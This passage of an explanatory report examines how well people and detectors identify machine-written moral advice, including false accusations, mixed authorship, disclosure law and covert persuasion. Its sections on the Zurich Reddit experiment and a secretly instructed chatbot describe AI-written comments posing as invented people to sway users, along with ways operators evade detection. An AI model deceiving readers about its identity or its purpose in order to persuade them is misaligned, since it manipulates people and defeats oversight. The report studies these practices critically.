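probability of a candidate = exp(−c × its Delta) / sum of exp(−c × Delta) over all candidates

With c set at 5, the Deltas of 0.5 and 0.83 in the earlier example give Model A a probability of 84 per cent. If both Deltas were 3 points higher, the disputed text would resemble neither model, but Model A's probability would still be 84 per cent, because the extra distance appears in every term and cancels out.

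The usual remedy is to let the program reject every candidate when its confidence falls below a threshold. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a test of attribution in several languages, explains that a threshold which correctly rejects texts by unknown models will also reject some by models on the list.

In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on book-length texts by ten recent models and found that thresholds did not work well. With plenty of training books, a classifier that counted short word sequences scored 0.96 out of 1 when the real author was on its list and 0.28 when it was not. The best method, one of their own, scored 0.58 on unlisted models. A version of that method rejected every book by ten human authors. However, the researchers had not adapted it to texts under 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the reply to the woman has about 85 words.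 If a counsellor wrote that reply, a program with only chatbots on its list and no option to reject them all would still name a chatbot.

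## Why stylistic evidence fails or accuses the wrong person

Even a detector that seldom misjudges human writing can produce many false accusations, because people write most of the replies on an ordinary forum. Suppose machines wrote 500 of a forum's 10,000 replies. A detector that catches 95 per cent of machine texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones would flag 475 machine replies and 95 human ones, so 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human texts, it would flag 475 human replies, and only half of its flags would be correct. A reader who is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of text, which is close to the best results for moral advice, would flag 350 machine replies and 2,850 human ones, so about 11 per cent of the reader's flags would be correct.

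The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of machine texts flagged / share of human texts flagged)

Before any flag, the odds that a text is machine-written are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag from the first detector multiplies those odds by 95, which gives 5 to 1. A flag from the second multiplies them by 19, which gives even odds, and a flag from the reader multiplies them by only 2.3. For 99 per cent of accusations to be right, a detector that caught 95 per cent of machine texts could wrongly flag only about one human text in 2,000.

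The formula requires the false positive rate for the people on this forum, but developers measure it on other people's writing, where the rate can be very different. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one public detector trained on English flagged 81.4 per cent of human passages in Kazakh. A better classifier in the same paper flagged 7.6 per cent of the human passages in the test set and 10.3 per cent of human text from the web. It still ranked unfamiliar human writing correctly against machine writing, but its cut-off for flagging text was no longer right.

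### Who gets accused

The best-known evidence of unfair accusations comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, and 5 per cent of the Americans'. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. Those 18 had especially predictable wording, probably because people with a limited vocabulary rely on common words. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, finds it ironic that the detectors flagged only 11.6 per cent of the TOEFL essays after an AI had revised them.

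Detectors have improved since then. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. They chose a detector that had done well in an informal survey, which may explain part of the improvement, but even the best of the seven detectors in 2023 had flagged 48 per cent of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so something else must explain the remaining gap between the two groups.

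Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. The detector Plagramme flagged 2 per cent of essays by foreign learners and 1 per cent of those by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' writing was less predictable than the children's, probably because they made more mistakes. The 2023 result is therefore a reason to distrust particular detectors on English essays, but does not show that every detector is biased against every non-native writer.

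The Czech tests also showed that a detector can be right for a bad reason. One detector, trained by the researchers, correctly classified 71.6 per cent of the schoolchildren's essays as human-written. The collection happened to contain non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the figure fell to 42.4 per cent.

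Careful human editing can also change a detector's verdict. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with versions corrected by professional editors. They ran 13 public detectors on the documents from before ChatGPT, where almost any flag would be a mistake. False positive rates ranged from zero for Binoculars to 100 per cent for one of the simple likelihood methods. The 100 per cent rate mainly reflects a badly placed cut-off, so the results in between are more informative. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25 to 32 per cent but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17 to 8 per cent. The paper reports somewhat different sizes for these changes elsewhere, but always in the same directions. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

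Ethicists, clergy and counsellors may be at particular risk of false accusation, because their work calls for careful, balanced prose. The Liang, Al Ali and Park studies covered student essays and academic writing, so they provide no error rate for sermons or counselling letters. Park's edited manuscripts are the closest comparison, and they suggest that the risk depends heavily on the detector.

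Language models can misread style, as did the inexperienced readers who suspected a neutral tone. In *Represented but misread* (2026), most of the tuned models that judged chat messages took long words and a formal, noun-heavy style as signs of AI. But the AI messages, which imitated a private group chat, were less formal than the students' own. A model that judges this way would suspect a chaplain who writes formally and would miss advice from an AI instructed to sound casual.

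A low average error rate can hide such a problem. Suppose counsellors and clergy wrote 500 of the forum's 9,500 human replies, and the detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate wrongly flagged 10 per cent of theirs. They would receive 50 of the 95 false accusations, although they wrote about 5 per cent of the human replies. Researchers could measure the real rate for these writers by running detectors on sermons and advice columns published before ChatGPT.

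### When a person and a model both wrote the reply

The stranger on the forum may have drafted the reply and asked a model to polish it, or rewritten a model's draft. Such mixed authorship is common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change the user's own text. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors that give only a yes or no often flagged human writing that an AI had barely polished, and struggled to tell light polishing from heavy.

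A wrong verdict about mixed text can harm the writer. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an international student who was given a zero after the detector Turnitin flagged "substantial amounts" of AI-generated content. The student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and thought the rules allowed it. The body that hears student complaints upheld the appeal.

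EditLens estimates how much an AI has changed a text. The researchers had models edit human texts with instructions such as "Fix any mistakes", and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. They then trained a network to predict that difference from the edited version alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. One round of AI editing raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average, but hardly changed the score of a machine text. When human experts edited machine texts, the score fell by 0.33 on average.

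EditLens correctly classified 90 per cent of texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 75 per cent for GPTZero and 73 per cent for Pangram. Three of the four researchers worked for the company behind Pangram, and the test texts resembled the training texts. But performance fell only slightly on emails and on text from an unfamiliar model, which makes the result more convincing.

A middling score could come from a person's draft that a model polished or from a model's draft that a person rewrote. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words, which shows where the editing is concentrated but not who wrote the original draft. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) tries to identify the original writer from the structure of the argument and the editor from the style of smaller units.

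AI editing also leaves different traces from AI writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 stylistic features in 273,420 AI-edited texts. A classifier based on these features separated fully AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.97, but reached only 0.80 when separating AI-edited text from human text. EditLens reached 0.97 on the second task. Two detectors may therefore disagree about a reply that a person wrote and a model polished.

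It is also unclear what "machine-written" should mean when the moral judgement is the person's own. Suppose the stranger told a model, "Say she shouldn't hide it, but she should go with him when he tells them", and the model wrote 85 words around that. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a way to divide the credit:

human share = (information in the text − information left once the person's input is known) / information in the text

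If the reply contained 300 bits of information and 240 remained after taking the instruction into account, the human share would be 20 per cent. This share is a sensible measure of who supplied the wording and detail, but a poor measure of who made the moral judgement. A choice between yes and no carries at most one bit on average, so the stranger could decide the whole moral question and get almost no credit for it.

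But a writer's judgement is sometimes lost when a model polishes the prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

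In the second part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models essays that students had already written. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. Someone who asks a model to tidy up moral advice could therefore post a judgement they never made. Comparing the draft with the final version can reveal this kind of change even though a detector cannot.

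### When people pick up models' words

Lists of telltale words are reliable only if people keep writing as they did before chatbots. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether speech had changed, using 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. They compared the use of "delve" with a forecast based on words that ChatGPT doesn't overuse but that had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after release, "delve" was about 44 per cent more common than forecast in science and technology podcasts. It later fell to 15 per cent below the forecast, perhaps because people had come to associate it with AI. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed more common than forecast.

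Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern. This is good evidence that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, though the test came only minutes after the game.

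People may adapt to the style of anyone they talk to. Blevins (2026) found in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* that ChatGPT's users adapted to its style about as much as people adapt to one another. But because millions of people talk to the same few models, ordinary imitation could spread the same words widely.

Evidence of a change in speech is mixed. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in some AI-associated words in unscripted English, but no significant rise in "delve", and it could not establish the cause. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that such words had become more common in news writing, though less sharply than in scientific English. Some journalists may have used a model, so the rise doesn't prove that their own habits changed.

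Suppose a word appears in 2 per cent of machine replies and 0.1 per cent of human ones. On the forum where machines wrote one reply in 20, a reply containing the word would have a 51 per cent chance of being machine-written. If people began using the word 50 per cent more often, about the typical peak increase that Yakura and colleagues found for the words ChatGPT favours most, the chance would fall to 41 per cent. Changes in the models can matter more. When editing text, later GPT models use "delve" less than people do, so the word has become weak evidence that a person wrote the text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a computing conference, therefore warns that a word list tested in one year soon goes out of date.

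### Longer texts, stricter cut-offs and other evidence

Defenders of detection can fairly reply that judging only longer texts and flagging only the clearest cases can avoid many of these errors. The bell-curve model of readers' accuracy shows how much this could help. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 70 per cent of both human and machine replies at 85 words, and each further stretch of text adds independent evidence. The distance between the human and machine curves then grows with the square root of the text's length. In the table, "equal" means the judge makes the same share of errors on human and machine texts, and "strict" means the judge wrongly flags one human text in 1,000.

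| Length in words | Cut-off | Machine replies caught (of 500) | People accused (of 9,500) | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Equal | 350 | 2,850 | 11% |
| 85 | Strict | 10 | 10 | 52% |
| 340 | Equal | 426 | 1,398 | 23% |
| 340 | Strict | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 850 | Equal | 476 | 462 | 51% |
| 850 | Strict | 295 | 10 | 97% |

Requiring strong evidence before calling a text machine-written works well for long texts, but it misses nearly all machine-written short replies. Strictness also reduces false positives in real detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled essays "AI" if they were submitted before ChatGPT existed. Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as well raised its false positive rate about tenfold.

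However, the table overstates how much longer texts help, because a writer's habits persist throughout a text. More text reduces errors caused by chance, such as one odd phrase, but if a counsellor's ordinary style resembles a chatbot's, it will only make the detector more confident in its mistake. Very short texts provide too little evidence. Hugging Face's *EditLens*, a public demonstration of the detector, advises users to enter at least 50 words and not to base consequential judgements about people on the result.

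A second detector helps less than it might seem to. All seven detectors in the 2023 study wrongly flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, because the same predictable wording misled them. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged about 3 at most. Corroboration has to come from something other than style, such as drafts, the account's history or a pattern across many posts. For example, a detector's result might bring the odds to even that a machine wrote the reply to the woman's question. If the reply appeared within a minute, and such speed were 20 times as common among machine replies as among human ones on that forum, the odds would rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

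Even a high detector score may be ambiguous. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" could refer to the chance that an AI wrote the text, the chance that the writer used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written, and none of them is proof of who wrote it. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, Turnitin itself warns that its result should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

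According to the law firm Steptoe, a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused a student of using AI after Turnitin gave an essay a score of 100 per cent, and the university upheld the accusation. The student sued and won. Newsday reports that the judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear the student's record. The judge ruled on the university's decision, not on Turnitin's accuracy. The woman on the forum has even less evidence than the university did, because she cannot ask to see the stranger's drafts.

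## Covert persuasion with machine-written moral arguments

Covert persuasion means trying to change people's views with machine-written text while hiding its source or purpose. It works on readers who, unlike the woman on the forum, don't wonder who wrote what they are reading. Most people seem not to wonder, since only 2.5 per cent of participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues suspected a machine before anyone mentioned one. A stylistic fingerprint can protect such readers only if they notice it unprompted or somebody else checks for it.

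### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without the participants' consent. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with machine-written comments, without disclosing who or what had written them.

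Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned posts to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas. The models produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

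| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users | 3% | 2–3% |
| Models, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Models, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Model, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |

The models earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, but the human rate includes people who wrote only a single line. A comparison with regular commenters is fairer, and the models in the generic condition still did better than 98 per cent of them. The rates come from only 478 posts, because the researchers excluded every post that its author later deleted. A delta shows only that someone found an argument convincing that day, on a forum people visit to hear objections. The Decoder reports that the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. That is lower than the rates in the study, presumably because the 1,783 comments include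 follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

Good arguments may not explain all of the models' success, because some of the comments described invented experiences. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several comments, including one by a supposed domestic violence shelter worker. Another, in which a man recalls being abused at 15, rambles, contradicts itself a little, and contains "lol", "uhhh" and a smiley. Anyone looking for hedging, balance and polish as signs of machine writing would have thought a person wrote it. The first-person story would have strengthened that impression,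 since Jakesch and colleagues found that readers associate such stories with human writers.

The researchers say that no user ever raised concerns that an AI had written the accounts' comments. Some people may have suspected this without saying so. But the accounts argued with users for four months and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so any suspicion did little to hinder them.

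Reddit itself did better than its users. The researchers disclosed 34 accounts, and the University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* reports that Reddit had removed 21 of them, although the order of events is unclear. The company says it learned of the experiment only afterwards. Both statements can be true, because a platform can remove an account as fake without knowing who runs it or that a language model writes its comments.

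### What followed

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users on 26 April, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

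The argument about feasibility is reasonable for individual users, since people can't be covertly persuaded by a machine if they know they are arguing with one. But it does not explain why the researchers never asked the moderators, who had worked with other research teams. The possibility that the moderators would refuse is hardly a reason not to ask. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving its users.

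A press report in the AI Incident Database says that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers in advance to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but that its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish. The committee announced a stricter review process that would involve consulting online communities beforehand. Reddit announced formal legal demands, and a Swiss data-protection official told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users.

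The extended abstract has therefore never become a full paper, and its results deserve some caution. It is still the closest thing to a test of the woman's situation, because the people who posted had asked for arguments and had no reason to expect a machine to reply. Their posts ranged from teachers' pay to sexual violence, so only some of the arguments were moral.

### Moral advice whose influence goes unnoticed

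An older experiment dealt with a purely moral question. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, as they report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Its answer changed with the wording of the question. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but its inconsistency gave the researchers advice on both sides. They kept three answers in favour of the sacrifice and three against, and gave each participant one at random. Because of the random assignment, if people's judgements followed the advice, the advice had to be the cause.

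Participants read the advice and then judged one of two classic dilemmas. In one, they could switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. Half of the participants knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. The other half read the same text attributed to "a moral advisor" and were not told that a machine had written it.

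The advice changed judgements in both dilemmas. In the bridge dilemma, where most people normally reject the sacrifice, the majority view depended on which advice people received. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference in either dilemma.

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have reached the same judgement without the advice, and 80 per cent said yes. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so if they had been right, the judgements they said they would have made without it would have been similar in both groups. Instead, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice mostly believed they would have favoured it anyway, while those who had read an argument against it mostly believed they would have opposed it. Only 67 per cent thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

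The size of the effect is uncertain. Of 1,851 people recruited, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 who later remembered both what the advice was and who gave it. They had planned this in advance, but attentive readers were probably more open to influence than the rest. No group judged the dilemmas without advice, so the experiment shows the difference between the two groups' judgments but not how much the advice changed each group's. The finding that people misjudge their own susceptibility does not depend on the exact size of the effect. It matters for covert persuasion because people who don't feel influenced have no reason to ask where the influence came from.

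Krügel and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should ideally give arguments on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask their models to do something similar by default. But a persuader who wants a particular verdict has to switch that default off, which also removes the even-handed tone that might have made a reader suspicious.

### Recognising an opponent in conversation

People may be better at recognising a machine when they can argue with it, but most visitors to a forum only read. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* that people who only read transcripts of conversations were less accurate at telling humans from machines than people who could ask the questions themselves.

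In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. Afterwards, those who had debated GPT-4 correctly identified their opponent as an AI about three times in four, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that its style was easy to spot. GPT-4 sounded more analytical, while people used "I" and "you" more and wrote more readable text.

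That figure is less impressive given that 48 per cent of participants who had debated a person also thought they had faced an AI. Participants were therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to say "AI" after debating an AI as after debating a person. On a forum where machines write one reply in 20, an equally reliable judgement of "AI" would raise the probability that a machine wrote a given reply from 5 per cent to about 8.

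In the study by Salvi and colleagues, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position than those who believed it was human, so recognising the machine did not protect people from its arguments either. Garcia and colleagues found the reverse for written moral answers. Salvi and colleagues stress that their own finding is only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may conclude that an opponent who argued so well must have been one.

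GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation, and about as persuasive as they were without it. The original article presented this as proof that personal information helps. However, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Zurich results were similar, with guesses about users' characteristics raising the success rate only from 17 to 18 per cent. A persuader may therefore gain little by profiling people, and skipping it would remove one thing that might give the operation away.

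### The cost of passing for human

Newer models can be more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a person, without being told which. Three of the four experiments concerned British policy issues. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement than ordinary members of the public, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The fourth experiment is closer to morality because it asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

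The advantage came mainly from faster, longer replies. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also seemed more human, by 7.5 points out of 100. An operator who wants an AI to pass for a person in live conversation must therefore give up most of its advantage over people.

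Slowing an AI down is a real but limited constraint. A slowed-down AI still argued as well as a coached champion, and an operator can run hundreds of them. Forum replies also aren't live, so nobody is surprised when 250 words appear after 15 minutes. The Zurich accounts behaved roughly this way.

Style was of little help in these conversations. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders, and it persuaded more when it made more checkable claims, whether or not they were accurate. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

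### A hidden purpose

People can know they are talking to a chatbot without knowing which view it has been instructed to promote. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For one group, it had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

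Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was still only a fifth of that of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the result. A passing remark of about 50 words is probably a weak form of persuasion.

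Users rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it. Both versions ran on the same models, so users were presumably reacting to the slant of the answers rather than to a machine-like style. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers.

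These results are reassuring about covert persuasion by a company that slips opinions into conversations about something else, but much less so about persuasion on forums. The woman has described her dilemma and asked what to do, so a persuader needs no excuse to raise the subject. Nobody can send test questions to a stranger's account and be confident of getting the machine's usual answers. Basic income is also a political question that many people have never thought about. It is unknown whether eight weeks of quiet moral advice would have a larger effect.

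### Why an account reveals more than a post

Somebody who can't identify one machine-written reply may still be able to identify the account that posts them. Suppose a detector gives each post a score, and that machine posts score half a standard deviation higher than human ones on average. For a single post, the AUROC is Φ(0.5 / √2), or about 0.64, which is only a little better than guessing. If the detector averages the scores of n posts from one account, the separation grows with the square root of n, as it does with the length of a text:

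d for n posts = 0.5 × √n

For 20 posts this is about 2.2 standard deviations, and the AUROC is about 0.94.

The calculation assumes that each post supplies independent evidence, but posts from one account share a writer, a range of subjects and often a set of instructions. A model told to write casually, for example, will hide the same clues in every post. If the scores of any two posts from the same account have a correlation of r, the separation is

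d for n posts = 0.5 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table compares independent posts with posts whose scores correlate at 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration. The last row uses 52 posts because the 34 Zurich accounts averaged about that many comments each.

| Posts from the account | AUROC if independent | AUROC if correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
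| 52 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

With a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of posts would not raise the AUROC above 0.79. Neither more posts nor longer texts can separate a machine from people who habitually write like one. The true correlation for moral advice is unknown. Rivera Soto and colleagues got much better results from five blog posts than from one, which suggests the benefit can be large when a detector starts with a strong signal.

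An operator can also post only a few times from each account. If 20 new accounts each post one reply, an investigator has 20 weak clues and no obvious reason to combine them.

### Careless and careful operators

The evidence on style mostly supports the view that detection catches careless operators and misses careful ones. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) said that AI-written discussions seemed too polished, too polite and too neutral, with no sarcasm or swearing. An operator can ask a model to change all of these traits. Choosing the right model may be enough to evade detection software. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect only one model, GPT-4o, in Reddit comments.

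But the conclusion is hard to test because nobody can count the operations that remain hidden. The Zurich experiment became public because the researchers reported it. If they hadn't, Reddit might have recorded 21 removed accounts as ordinary spam.

Sounding like a person may also make a model less persuasive. The community-aligned model, which had learned from the forum's own successful comments, earned deltas only about half as often as the generic models. The gap is about two standard errors if the groups were equal in size, so it is probably real. The slowed-down AI's lost advantage points the same way. However, the community-aligned model still did three times as well as the average human comment, and neither experiment tested whether the disguised text was harder to detect.

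Evidence from outside the text is harder to disguise, though not impossible. If someone posts as a counsellor in March and as a teenager in May from the same account, the contradiction reveals the deception, whatever the writing style. Replies that arrive within seconds are also suspicious, but the Zurich researchers removed that clue by adding random delays. Reddit can look for accounts that share an internet connection or vote for one another, which its users can't see. A long, innocent posting history is weaker evidence of a genuine user than it seems, since Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how people can buy old accounts. It also notes that Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when it already suspects a bot.

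If the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, had kept the request that produced a comment, that record would show both that a machine wrote the text and what the operator wanted it to achieve. No analysis of style can show both. But the company would need a reason to search, and it would find nothing if the operator had used a model such as Llama 3.1, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run privately. The woman on the forum cannot see these records, but she can read the stranger's other replies, unless the stranger used a new account for each one.

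## Disclosure rules and what labels do to readers

Disclosure means telling readers that a text or conversation comes from an AI system. If the stranger on the forum had to disclose using a model, the woman could stop looking for clues in the prose. The European Union, California and China all have disclosure laws, but only China's clearly covers a private individual who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum.

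### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and three of its duties matter for written advice. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names, must ensure that people who interact directly with a system know it is an AI. They must also mark the system's output in a form that software can read, and provide a way to detect the mark. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose machine-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

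An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a deadline that has just passed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these duties apply, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A chatbot that gives moral advice falls under the first duty. One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough, but it can't be buried in the terms and conditions. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with people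 who are in distress or may become attached to the chatbot.

Whether the first duty applies to a forum reply depends on who posts it. A bot that posts by itself must disclose that it is an AI, and the Commission also wants AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. If a person copies the reply from a chatbot, the first duty doesn't apply, because the woman is not interacting with the system. The third duty doesn't help her either, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a family's debt is hardly a matter of public interest. Reddit has no duty under Article 50 when it only carries other people's posts, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve any marks.

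A company that secretly posted machine-written arguments about assisted dying would have to disclose their origin, because it would be acting professionally on a matter of public interest. It would be exempt only if someone had properly reviewed the text, including its facts, and a person or organisation took public responsibility for publishing it. Under the same exception, a newspaper may print a machine-written advice column without a label if an editor has checked its substance and not just its spelling. The readers in the study by Howe and colleagues could not distinguish GPT-4's answers from columnists', so they would probably never find out that a machine had written the column.

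Research may also be exempt from these duties. The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might therefore be lawful under Article 50, although the original used commercial models, which were not developed solely for research. The researchers would still have to follow data-protection law and ethical standards.

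The marking duty has an exception for light editing, such as correcting grammar without changing a text's meaning, style or intent. The exception is sensible but hard to apply automatically. In one case, Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar but reversed a student's reason for opposing self-driving cars.

### California and China

California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must always disclose this to users they know are minors. The state's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed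 to August 2026, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text.

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to text from chatbots and writing tools, and hidden labels to each file's metadata. People who post machine-written content online must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels. If they find none but detect other traces of AI generation, they must label the post as suspected AI content.

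| Rule | Chatbot giving moral advice | Forum reply | Advice column |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people they are interacting with an AI | Yes | Only if a bot posts it | No |
| EU: machine-readable marking | Yes | Yes, when the system generates it | Yes, beyond light editing |
| EU: disclose published text | No | Only professional use on a matter of public interest | Only on a matter of public interest and without editorial review |
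| California: bot law | Only deception to sell or to win votes | Only if a bot posts it, for the same purposes | No |
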